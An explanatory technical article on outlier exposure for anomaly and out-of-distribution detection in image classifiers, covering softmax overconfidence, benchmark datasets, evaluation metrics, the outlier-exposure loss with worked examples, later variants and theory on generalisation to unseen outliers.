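# Outlier exposure for anomaly detection: what training on auxiliary outliers does and does not generalise to

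## Unfamiliar inputs and how detectors are measured

Outlier exposure trains a machine-learning classifier to respond with low confidence to inputs of a kind it has no label for. Alongside its ordinary labelled data, the classifier trains on unrelated data, called auxiliary outliers, and learns to be less confident on them. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) named the method and reported that the effect carries over to types of outlier absent from training. The method's usefulness depends on how far the effect carries over, because nobody who uses a classifier in a clinic or on a road can list in advance every kind of input it will receive.

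The problem goes by several names. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes these as research fields that developed separately while working on closely related tasks. Strictly, anomaly detection allows for some anomalies in the training data, whereas out-of-distribution detection starts from clean data, usually in several labelled classes. Hendrycks and colleagues use both terms for the same experiments, nearly all of which start from clean data.

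### Confident answers where no label fits

Take a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, and show it an aeroplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use this case to explain why the network may well answer "cat" or "dog" with great confidence. For each label the network computes a number, a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

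p(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

where K is the number of labels. The probabilities sum to 1 by construction, so the cat-or-dog classifier has to divide the whole of its probability between cat and dog, with no share left over for "neither". Only the differences between logits matter. Logits of 4 for cat and 0 for dog give 98% for cat, and so do logits of −6 and −10, although the second pair might reflect an image with very little of either animal in it. The exponential also magnifies small leads: one point gives 73%, four points 98%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, blame this fast growth for much of the misplaced confidence. They fed pure random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

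Ordinary training does not correct this. Every training photograph shows a cat or a dog, so training rewards features that distinguish cats from dogs, but not features that distinguish both from aeroplanes. If an aeroplane's tail fin triggers a feature that usually goes with pointed ears, the cat logit rises. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its internal features for dogs and cats overlapped so heavily that a detector based on distances between features separated the dogs from the familiar classes barely better than chance.

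*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical explanation for some of this. It studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and set negative ones to zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually stays inside one region. There the logits grow at different rates, so the gap between the largest and the rest widens without limit and the softmax probability of one label tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under a mild condition on the weights. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly cover images, but it does show that confidence need not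 fall as inputs get stranger. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture would remove the problem, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding a particular kind of class does so.

### Kinds of unfamiliar data

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind the classifier learned to label. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or outliers, come from another source or class, and none of the classifier's labels applies to them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and gave one in *OpenOOD v1.5*. They call a distribution OOD if, for any percentage below 100, some region of inputs and labels contains more than that percentage of its probability and practically none of the ID distribution's. For example, a picture of a car labelled "car" has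 zero probability in a collection of labelled animals.

The aeroplane is a case of semantic shift, a change in what the input shows. Covariate shift is a change in how the input looks that leaves its correct label the same, as with a blurred dog or a cartoon cat. An ideal system would flag the aeroplane and label the blurred dog correctly. Test sets often mix the two kinds of shift, so a detector can score well by responding to how the images look rather than what they show. Zhang and colleagues left two once-popular sets of resized images out of their benchmark because obvious artefacts made detection trivial.

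Near-OOD data closely resemble the ID data, and far-OOD data plainly differ from them. For the cat-or-dog classifier, a fox would be near-OOD and a page of text far-OOD. The dividing line is partly a matter of convention. Zhang and colleagues used content to separate near from far for small images. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that content gave no clear division, so they grouped its outlier sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, which means that "near" on ImageNet is partly a label for difficulty.

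A handful of image sets recur throughout the research:

| Image set | Contents |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplane, bird and truck; 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format and size, with 100 different classes |
| SVHN | Photographs of house numbers, 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes, one per digit |
| ImageNet | Photographs in many classes; the usual version, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images |
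| Tiny ImageNet | 200 of the ImageNet classes, at 64 × 64 pixels |
| Places365 | About 1.8 million photographs of scenes, in 365 classes |
| Textures | Images of surface textures, which usually serve as test outliers |

CIFAR-100 is the ID data in some experiments and the test outliers in others, where it is a standard near-OOD test set for CIFAR-10. Some classes in the two datasets overlap. CIFAR-10 has a "truck" class and CIFAR-100 has a "pickup truck" class, so a CIFAR-10 classifier is penalised for confidently labelling a pickup as a truck. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images from their tests because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

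### A detector that needs no outliers

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses the classifier's softmax output. It flags an input if the highest class probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), falls below a chosen threshold. The detector is post-hoc because it requires no outliers in training and no change to the classifier.

The rule does not need outliers to get low confidence. They only have to get less than ID inputs do. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues trained gave an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on SVHN house numbers and 76.4% on CIFAR-100. Those gaps are what MSP exploits. (The house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10, drew more confidence than the near-OOD photographs, so "far" is no guarantee of an easy catch.)

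Later post-hoc detectors were designed to widen the gaps between ID and outlier scores. ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) presented in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and slightly changes the pixels to raise the top probability, which tends to rise more for ID images than for outliers. Its settings were chosen using 1,000 held-out images from each outlier set under test, so its results depend on some prior access to those outliers. MSP is a simpler rule, but Li and colleagues still considered it highly competitive in 2025, even though they argued that the whole family of such detectors is based on a mistake.

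### Modelling the normal or learning from both sides

Like MSP, the older one-class methods use only ID data. They model what is normal, on the reasoning that nobody can list the anomalies in advance. Salehi and colleagues treat one-class methods as the extreme case of recognition with unknown classes, where only one class is known. Deep SVDD, a well-known example, trains a network to map normal inputs close to a single point and uses an input's distance from that point as its outlier score. However, a network can satisfy this objective perfectly by mapping every input, including anomalies, to that point, and Salehi and colleagues note that long training does lead Deep SVDD to this solution. Autoencoders compress an input and then rebuild it, and the rebuilding error is the score. This method assumes that a network trained on normal data will rebuild anomalies badly, but that assumption often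 fails.

Binary classification avoids the collapse because it learns a boundary between examples of normal and anomalous inputs. However, that boundary depends on which anomalies somebody collected. Liang and colleagues considered training on outliers but rejected the idea because there are infinitely many possible outliers, which they thought made retraining intractable, and because a network that had to handle them all might need to be extremely large.

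Outlier exposure trains on examples of outliers, as binary classification does, but aims to detect kinds of outlier it was not trained on, as one-class methods do. It keeps the original classification task and adds a term to the training objective that evens out the class probabilities on auxiliary outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a large and varied sample teaches cues that also work on other kinds of outlier, not that it covers every possible one. Researchers still dispute whether any sample can represent unknown outliers in this way. A fair test has to keep the test outliers separate from the auxiliary ones. If their classes overlap, the task becomes ordinary binary classification, a fault that Zhang and colleagues found in the first version of their own benchmark.

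### Scores and what they count

A detector gives each input an outlier score, and raising or lowering the threshold trades missed outliers against false alarms. Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier receives 20 photographs of cats and dogs and 20 outliers, and its confidence comes out as follows:

| Confidence (MSP) | Cats and dogs (ID) | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 3 |
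| 0.80 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score (here, a lower confidence) than a random ID input. The 20 outliers and 20 ID photographs form 400 pairs. Each of the 16 outliers at 0.60 has lower confidence than 19 of the ID photographs, each of the three at 0.90 has lower confidence than ten, and the one at 0.995 has lower confidence than none. The outlier therefore has the lower confidence in 334 of the 400 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 83.5%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector would score 100%.

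AUROC depends only on how the scores are ordered, so it can be high even when a classifier is very confident about outliers. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise still had an AUROC of 90%, because it was usually more confident about real digits. The ordering also becomes unreliable when outliers are similar enough to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a part-of-speech tagger for newspaper text, and its AUROC was only 61% when the outliers were weblog text.

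AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, takes into account how rare outliers are. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers. AUPR averages precision over the thresholds that catch each outlier in turn, which gives about 88% in the example. With 100 cats and dogs instead of 20, in the same proportions, AUPR drops to about 66% and AUROC stays the same. Hendrycks and colleagues test with this ratio of one outlier to five ID inputs, at which guessing gives an AUPR of about 17%. An AUPR figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the ratio and whether the outliers or the ID inputs count as the positives.

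The false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95) measures performance at a single threshold, but papers define it in two incompatible ways. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positives and measure the share of ID data flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. In the example, catching 19 of the 20 outliers requires a threshold just above 0.90, which also flags ten of the 20 cats and dogs, so FPR95 is 50%. Liang and colleagues, and many later papers, treat ID data as the positives and measure the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID data. With the same detector and scores, accepting 19 of the 20 cats and dogs puts the threshold just below 0.80, which also accepts four of the 20 outliers, so FPR95 is 20%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

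Papers still differ on whether outliers or ID data count as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) observes that studies cite one another while switching between the two conventions without saying so, and *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) reports the same mismatch. Zhang and colleagues follow the 2018 choice of outliers as positives, whereas *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID data as positive. Readers can therefore compare FPR95 values from different papers only after checking which group the 95% refers to.

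The choice also matters in practice because an operator can set a threshold that accepts 95% of ID data from ID data alone, whereas setting one that catches 95% of outliers requires examples of those outliers. The false alarm rate at the second threshold therefore measures how well a detector separates the test sets, but nobody could have set that threshold in advance for unknown anomalies.

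## How outlier exposure trains a classifier

Hendrycks and colleagues write the training objective of outlier exposure (OE) as a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = average of L(f(x), y) over ID data + λ × average of L_OE(f(x′)) over auxiliary outliers

Here f is the model, x is an ID input with label y, and x′ is an auxiliary outlier. L is the loss the model would have had without OE, and the number λ (lambda) sets how heavily the outliers count. The choice of outlier loss, L_OE, depends on the detector. For a classifier that flags inputs by MSP, it is the cross-entropy from the model's output to the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K labels a probability of 1/K:

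L_OE = −(1/K) × [log p(label 1) + … + log p(label K)]

The formula contains no correct answer for x′, so the auxiliary outliers need no labels.

### The outlier loss in numbers

Suppose a model sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks, and one of its auxiliary outliers is a school bus. The table gives the outlier loss for three possible outputs, using natural logarithms.

| Cat | Dog | Truck | MSP | Outlier loss |
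|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 3.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 2.00 |
| 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.10 |

For the confident output in the top row, the loss is (4.61 + 4.61 + 0.02)/3 = 3.08, and nearly all of it comes from the two labels with almost no probability. The flat output in the bottom row has a loss of log 3, or 1.10, which is the lowest possible value with three labels. In the middle row, the top probability is half that of the top row, but the loss is still high because "cat" has almost no probability. The training target is an even spread over all the labels, which is stricter than a low MSP. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the same cross-entropy instead of MSP as the outlier score, the average AUROC of their Tiny ImageNet classifier rose from 92.2% to 95.5%.

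Each training step runs two random batches through the same network, one of labelled ID photographs and one of auxiliary outliers. Suppose each batch holds a single image. The model labels a cat correctly with 80% probability and labels the bus a truck with 98% probability. The cat's loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22, and the bus's is 3.08. With λ at 0.5, the total is 0.22 + 0.5 × 3.08 = 1.76. The training algorithm computes how a small change in each weight would affect the total, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. If later steps made the bus's predicted probabilities equal across all classes and left the cat's unchanged, the total would fall to 0.77.

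For the bus, the slope of the outlier loss with respect to each logit is that label's probability minus 1/K, which is +0.65 for "truck" and −0.32 for each of the other two. The training step therefore lowers the truck logit and raises the others, by smaller amounts as the probabilities become more equal. The loss on the cat photograph raises the logit for its correct label. The same weights produce both outputs, so the total loss can only become small if the network learns features that distinguish ID data from the outliers. After training, the detector thresholds MSP as before, without using the outliers.

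Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and the classifier lost almost no accuracy at these values. They chose λ early on with a separate set of validation outliers, which for images included noise, blends of two ID images, and ID images cut into 16 patches and shuffled.

### Earlier training against outliers

*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) had already used the uniform target. It penalised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output on outliers. This penalty equals the cross-entropy above minus the constant log K, so it produces the same updates.

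They differed in how they obtained outliers. Lee and colleagues thought it infeasible to sample every type, so they proposed training on outliers close to the ID data, hoping that low confidence there would extend to outliers farther away. They illustrated this with two clusters of points on a plane. A network trained with 100 outliers scattered over a large square remained overconfident in areas near the clusters, while one trained with 100 outliers from a smaller square around the clusters was confident only on the clusters.

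For images, they produced nearby outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Their generator minimised two terms. One was low when its images passed for ID data, and the other was low when the classifier's output on them was close to uniform. Together, these terms should push the images towards the sparse edge of the ID data. Each round of training updated the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier.

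Lee and colleagues first tested their loss with real outliers, and the results were uneven. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN house numbers as its only outliers. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it rejected 99.8% of house numbers, compared with 13.7% after ordinary training. But it rejected only 9.9% of Tiny ImageNet photographs, down from 13.6% after ordinary training, and 10.5% of LSUN scene photographs, down from 14.0%. When they swapped the datasets, the house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers rejected nearly everything in all four outlier sets, including three that were absent from its training. Both experiments used the same loss, so the difference in results came from the data.

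Two other methods from 2018 also used outliers in training. Like OE, the method of Dhamija, Günther and Boult trained classifiers to give even probabilities on outliers, in this case background classes, which are images of things outside the label set. Salehi and colleagues regard background modelling and OE as the same idea, which two fields each took to be new. Malinin and Gales proposed prior networks, which output a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities instead of a single set. Training makes this distribution sharp for ID data and flat for outliers, so the network can distinguish an ambiguous ID image from an unfamiliar one.

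OE replaced the generated outliers with large, varied collections of real data. The CIFAR and SVHN classifiers used web images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, and the text classifiers used sentences from Wikipedia. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave each classifier one group of settings for all its test outliers. By their account, Lee and colleagues had tuned the classifier and the GAN separately for each type of test outlier, using samples of that type, which makes the two papers' published results hard to compare. The shared settings probably matter more for the question of generalisation than the real data does, because a detector's performance on anomalies it was tuned on is weak evidence of how it would cope with unexpected ones.

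### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

In most of their experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues applied OE to a classifier that had already finished ordinary training. For the smaller image sets they fine-tuned it for ten epochs, or passes through the ID data. They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from the start, and it did better on both counts:

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Classification error | ID images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers |
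|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.16% | 34.94% |
| Fine-tuning with OE | 5.27% | 9.50% |
| OE from scratch | 4.26% | 6.15% |

They still preferred fine-tuning because it takes less time and sometimes less memory. Fine-tuning already produced most of the drop in false alarms, and it raised classification error by 0.11 points.

### Other models and other outputs

A density model has no labels to spread probability over. It estimates how likely an image is, and a low likelihood should reveal an outlier. In practice this can fail badly: PixelCNN++, a density model that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, gave house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, for an AUROC of 15.8%. Their outlier loss for this model compares an ID image x with an outlier x′:

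L_OE = max{0, N + nll(x) − nll(x′)}

where N is the number of pixels and nll is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less likely images. The loss is zero once the outlier's nll exceeds the ID image's by at least one unit per pixel, so training does not push the two apart indefinitely. After two epochs of fine-tuning, the AUROC on house numbers was 75.8%. Language models, which also estimate likelihoods, kept the uniform target, spread in their case over all the words or characters that could come next.

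Another version uses a confidence branch, an extra output b(x) between 0 and 1 that DeVries and Taylor (2018) proposed as an estimate of the classifier's confidence. OE adds 0.5 × log b(x′) to the loss for outliers x′, which pushes b(x′) towards 0. This cut the false alarm rate for CIFAR-10 from 38.7% to 20.8%, again at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers.

An alternative is to give outliers a label of their own. A classifier with such a reject class has K + 1 outputs, the extra one meaning "none of these". Hendrycks and colleagues tried this and found it less competitive than training for even probabilities over the original labels. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, argued for the reject class in the case Lee and colleagues had in mind, where all the training outliers lie close to the ID data. They trained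 small networks on two clusters of points with outliers close around them, then tested points from a much larger square. The network trained with uniform targets was highly confident about many of the distant points, whereas the network with a reject class put the test outliers in that class.

Vernekar and colleagues base their explanation on Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks. Training with uniform targets on outliers near the clusters does not stop one logit from outgrowing the rest far away. With a reject class, the largest logit far away can be the reject logit, although they could not prove that training would produce this result. When their training outliers covered the whole square, both designs worked and neither was clearly better. The broad outlier collections used in OE are closer to this case, so the argument does not show which design OE should use.

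More recent results are also inconclusive. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary OE with OCL, which assigns outliers to an extra class. OCL had the higher AUROC on far-OOD data in all three experiments: 96.7% against 96.0% for CIFAR-10, 83.7% against 81.4% for CIFAR-100, and 89.8% against 88.2% for a 200-class version of ImageNet. The two methods were roughly level on near-OOD data.

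The energy score deals with a different weakness of softmax, which depends only on the differences between logits. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits z:

E(x) = −log[exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

An input's energy is the negative log of the sum of its exponentiated logits, and a higher energy indicates an outlier. Softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of 4 and 0 as for logits of −6 and −10, but the energy is −4.02 for the first pair and 5.98 for the second. Energy-based outlier training replaces the uniform target with two margins, a lower one for in-distribution (ID) data and a higher one for outliers. An ID input is penalised if its energy is above the lower margin, and an outlier is penalised if its energy is below the higher one. The penalty is the square of the distance to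 the margin.

Energy training has not reliably improved on ordinary OE. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list worse results for it on two benchmarks. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID data, the energy-trained classifier accepts 18.2% of outliers for CIFAR-10, compared with 13.8% for OE, and 66.9% for ImageNet-1K, compared with 61.9%. The CIFAR-10 gap comes from the Textures and Places365 test sets; both methods accept few outliers from the other three.

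### Whether the target should be even

Wan and colleagues object to the uniform target. They point out that a school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, and that training the model to rate every label equally discards this information. They call this over-softening and claim that it narrows the gap between the model's confidence on ID data and on outliers.

Their remedy, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), derives each outlier's target from the model's own output. It divides the logits by a temperature T and applies softmax again. If the logits for the bus are 1 for cat, 1 for dog and 4 for truck, the model gives "truck" 91%. With T = 2, this drops to 69%, and these softer probabilities become the target. As the output moves towards the target, the next target becomes softer. Training adjusts T along with the weights, using one loss term that pulls the targets towards uniform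 and another that pulls the model's output towards the targets.

The mathematical case for AOE is weak. Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the confidence gap, but lowering that limit would not necessarily shrink the gap. The formula does not obviously support their reading either. With the variance of the outlier outputs held constant and the unspecified remainder ignored, the limit rises as the average difference between an outlier's top two logits shrinks to zero. This is expected, because a perfectly even output has the lowest possible MSP. Any harm from uniform targets would have to come from side effects on ID data or unseen outliers, which the derivation does not model.

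The experiments are better evidence, though the gains are uneven. These are the percentages of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID data, for the better of two training schedules overall:

| ID data | Near-OOD, OE | Near-OOD, AOE | Far-OOD, OE | Far-OOD, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8 | 17.4 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7 | 30.1 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 52.6 | 50.8 | 35.2 | 33.1 |

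Wan and colleagues obtained their largest improvement, on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18. With a WideResNet, the figure fell only from 36.3% to 35.0%. It is also unclear whether preserving resemblances explains the gain. In another test, they gave outliers random soft labels, which carry no information about what an outlier looks like, and the CIFAR-100 far-OOD figure still fell to 50.2%, about half the improvement. Results for random labels varied considerably between runs, however.

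Wan and colleagues acknowledge that AOE has little advantage when the auxiliary outliers are far from every ID class, because its targets are then nearly uniform. On far-OOD data for the 200-class ImageNet, AOE's AUROC of 89.2% was higher than OE's but lower than the 90.1% of plain MSP on a classifier trained without outliers.

### Separating the features

The versions so far act on the network's final outputs. RecOE, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, acts on the feature vector, the list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits. The idea is that ID features vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and that outlier features vary along different ones. RecOE learns two sets of directions, each of which spans a subspace, one for ID data and one for auxiliary outliers. It projects a feature vector z onto a subspace and measures what the projection loses:

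E = ‖z − UUᵀz‖²

where the columns of U are the directions. (RecOE first scales z to length 1 and subtracts an average.) An ID input should lose little in the ID subspace and much in the outlier subspace, so the detector subtracts the ID loss from the outlier loss and flags inputs with a low result.

Training combines the usual classification loss with three others. One makes each subspace fit its own data, one penalises inputs that the opposite subspace reconstructs too well, and a small third term penalises directions that the subspaces share. Training updates the network's weights along with the subspaces. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID data, RecOE accepted 4.4% of outliers for CIFAR-10 and 36.3% for ImageNet-1K, compared with 13.8% and 61.9% for OE. Most of the gain on ImageNet does not seem to require the outlier subspace, since a version with the ID subspace alone accepted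 38.2%.

The ImageNet-1K result relied on auxiliary outliers from a much larger collection, ImageNet-21K. Shen and colleagues also ran a harder test with 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. In that test, RecOE accepted fewer test outliers than OE (63.6% against 69.2%), but its AUROC was worse (80.8% against 85.8%). The two measures can rank the methods differently because the acceptance rate counts all accepted outliers equally, while AUROC drops much further if an accepted outlier scores higher than most of the ID data. Some outliers probably did so here.

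Shen and colleagues take the test as a sign that RecOE does not depend solely on a diverse auxiliary set. The evidence is thin, because RecOE's clear lead over OE disappeared when the auxiliary set changed, and nearly two thirds of the test outliers still went undetected. They also note that RecOE has no guarantee for types of outlier absent from training.

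## What theory says about outliers absent from training

RecOE has no guarantee for unseen types of outlier, which is not unusual. The OE loss determines a classifier's ideal output only where there is training data, and a short calculation gives that output.

### The best output at a single input

Let p(x) be the density of ID data at an input x, which measures how thickly ID inputs cluster there, and let q(x) be the density of auxiliary outliers. Let p(k|x) be the probability that an ID input at x has label k. Suppose the model is flexible enough to set its output at x without changing its output anywhere else. If it gives label k the probability f_k, then x contributes this much to the expected loss:

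−p(x) × [sum over k of p(k|x) log f_k] − λq(x) × [sum over k of (1/K) log f_k]

Both parts are weighted sums of log f_k, so they combine into a single sum in which log f_k has the weight

w_k = p(x)p(k|x) + λq(x)/K

The loss is lowest when the probabilities f_k are proportional to these weights, just as ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The weights add up to p(x) + λq(x), so the best output is

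f_k = [p(x)p(k|x) + λq(x)/K] / [p(x) + λq(x)]

The formula is easier to read in terms of the ID share, r(x) = p(x)/[p(x) + λq(x)]:

f_k = r(x)p(k|x) + [1 − r(x)]/K

The best output is a weighted average of an ordinary classifier's answer and an even spread over the labels. For example, the cat, dog and truck classifier, with λ at 0.5, might see an image that is unmistakably a cat but lies where ID data and outliers are equally dense. The image's ID share is 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, so "cat" gets 78% and the other two labels get 11% each. If outliers were ten times as dense as ID data there, "cat" would get 44%.

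Confidence therefore depends on the ratio of p to q, not on p alone. An input that is very rare among ID data still gets full confidence if it is much rarer among the auxiliary outliers. λ changes the ID shares but not their order.

Where p and q are both close to zero, the formula still gives a value, but the classifier's output barely affects the loss because almost no training examples lie nearby. Where both densities are exactly zero, the formula is undefined (0/0). The classifier's output in such regions depends on how the network extrapolates from its training data.

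### A one-dimensional example

Suppose each input is a single number, the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ is 0.5. The table gives the ID share for two sets of auxiliary outliers, one normal with mean 4 and variance 1, and the other uniform between −10 and 10.

| Input x | ID share, outliers around 4 | ID share, outliers uniform |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.0000 | 0.0053 |
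| 0 | 0.9998 | 0.9410 |
| 2 | 0.6667 | 0.6835 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 0.0053 |
| 12 | 0.0000 | 1.0000 |

With the auxiliary outliers around 4, the detector classifies an input at −4 as ID with near certainty and even ranks it above 0, the centre of the ID data. This is because the logarithm of p/(λq) is 8.69 − 4x, which keeps rising as x decreases. The detector has learned from the outliers only to reject inputs on their side of the ID data.

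Training data barely constrain the output at −4, because only one or two of 50,000 ID examples would fall below that point, and practically none would fall below −8. Logistic regression, the simplest classifier that could do this job, would still extend the straight line to −4 and beyond, because it can represent the line exactly. A more complicated network's output might bend back towards low confidence, but nothing in the loss would make it do so.

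With uniform outliers, −4 and 4 fall on the correct side, but 12 does not. It lies just outside the outliers' range, where the outlier density is zero, so even an ID density of about 2 × 10⁻³² gives an ID share of 1. That value is only formal, because no sample of realistic size would contain a point there.

Covering the whole input space with auxiliary outliers is practical in one dimension, where 50,000 uniform outliers put 2,500 in every unit of length, but not for images. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and splitting the range of each number in half divides the space into about 10⁹²⁵ cells. Uniform samples from that space look like static, and none will resemble a photograph.

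*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) offers a more hopeful result for synthetic anomalies. It shows that they let a classifier model anomalies in low-density regions, and it proves optimal convergence guarantees for neural networks trained with them. This supports filling empty regions with synthetic anomalies, but the guarantees concern behaviour as the sample grows, and images have too many such regions to fill.

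Other researchers have tried to control the extrapolation directly. Besides their theorem on ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues proposed a training method for images that penalises the highest confidence it can find in a neighbourhood around each noise image. Salehi and colleagues explain that penalising confidence only at single points would take many samples to enforce low confidence over the whole out-distribution.

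*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* adds an extra class to a ReLU network without needing any outliers. Far enough from the training data, this class is guaranteed to dominate the original ones. The guarantee does not help with outliers closer to the training data, such as a fox shown to the cat-or-dog classifier.

### What the different losses estimate

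In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved the formula for the best output. They also derived the optimal outputs for several related methods and asked which of these optima rank inputs in the same order, and so have the same AUROC and FPR95 on any test data.

All the methods combine the ID share r with m, the highest class probability that an ideal ordinary classifier would give.

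| Method | Score at its optimum |
|---|---|
| Binary classifier, ID against outliers | r |
| Energy training with outliers | same order as r |
| Reject class, scored by 1 minus its probability | r |
| Reject class, scored by the highest ordinary label | r × m |
| OE, scored by MSP | r × (m − 1/K) + 1/K |
| Density model of ID data | same order as r with uniform noise as the outliers |

The last row may help explain why density models are so bad at detecting image outliers, as with the one that assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. A density model at its optimum ranks inputs exactly as a classifier trained to tell photographs from static does, and there is little reason to expect that classifier to separate one kind of photograph from another.

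If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the auxiliary ones, r alone is the best possible score, and OE's use of m only distorts the ranking. With unseen outliers, m can help. Suppose a ten-class classifier is given an unfamiliar image that resembles nothing in the auxiliary set, so r is 0.95, but the probability is split among the ordinary classes, so m is only 0.4. A clear ID photograph has an r of 0.90 and an m of 0.95. A binary classifier, which uses only r, ranks the unfamiliar image as more ID-like than the photograph. OE ranks the photograph higher, with a confidence of 0.87 against 0.39 for the unfamiliar image.

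Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using nearly nine million images from OpenImages as auxiliary outliers. The table gives the percentage of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID data. The last column is the average over seven outlier sets absent from training.

| Detector | OpenImages | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Unseen sets, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 63.7 | 47.9 | 60.4 | 53.0 |
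| Binary output (r) | 0.04 | 4.7 | 77.5 | 19.6 |
| OE | 3.5 | 9.6 | 54.1 | 15.2 |

The binary output caught almost all outliers of the kind it was trained on, yet it accepted more CIFAR-100 images than an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. OE did slightly better than the ordinary classifier on the same images. This is to be expected if r reflects the auxiliary set and m supplies a second, independent reason for doubt. The averages overstate how well both detectors trained on outliers do on hard cases, because three of the seven sets are resized classroom scenes and two kinds of noise, all of which both detectors rejected.

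With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the pattern partly reversed. The binary output had the better average (31.9% against 35.0% for OE), mostly because of its results on house numbers. OE did worse than the ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, accepting 84.6% of the images against 80.6%. Over five combinations of datasets, the methods that used outliers with one of these scores averaged between 18% and 20%, against 61% for the ordinary classifier. The choice of loss seems to matter much less than whether auxiliary outliers are used at all.

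The choice would matter for a hypothetical classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin is the same in all K countries, so the best an ordinary classifier can do with a photograph of that side is to give each country a probability of 1/K. If the auxiliary outliers are poker chips, OE trains the model to give each country 1/K for those too, so a genuine coin and a poker chip get the same confidence even though the model trained on both. A reject class or a binary output would separate them easily. The same problem could arise wherever ID data include inputs that are ambiguous across all the labels.

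These comparisons concern ideal outputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that a real network may approach its optimum arbitrarily slowly and that each method brings its own biases. In one experiment, they trained the binary classifier and the label classifier either as two separate networks or as two outputs of one network, then combined the outputs in the way OE does. The loss functions have the same optimum in both designs, so the pointwise calculation predicts no difference. The shared network nevertheless accepted fewer unseen outliers than the separate networks did, 16.1% rather than 21.4% for CIFAR-10 and 33.1% rather than 41.9% for CIFAR-100.

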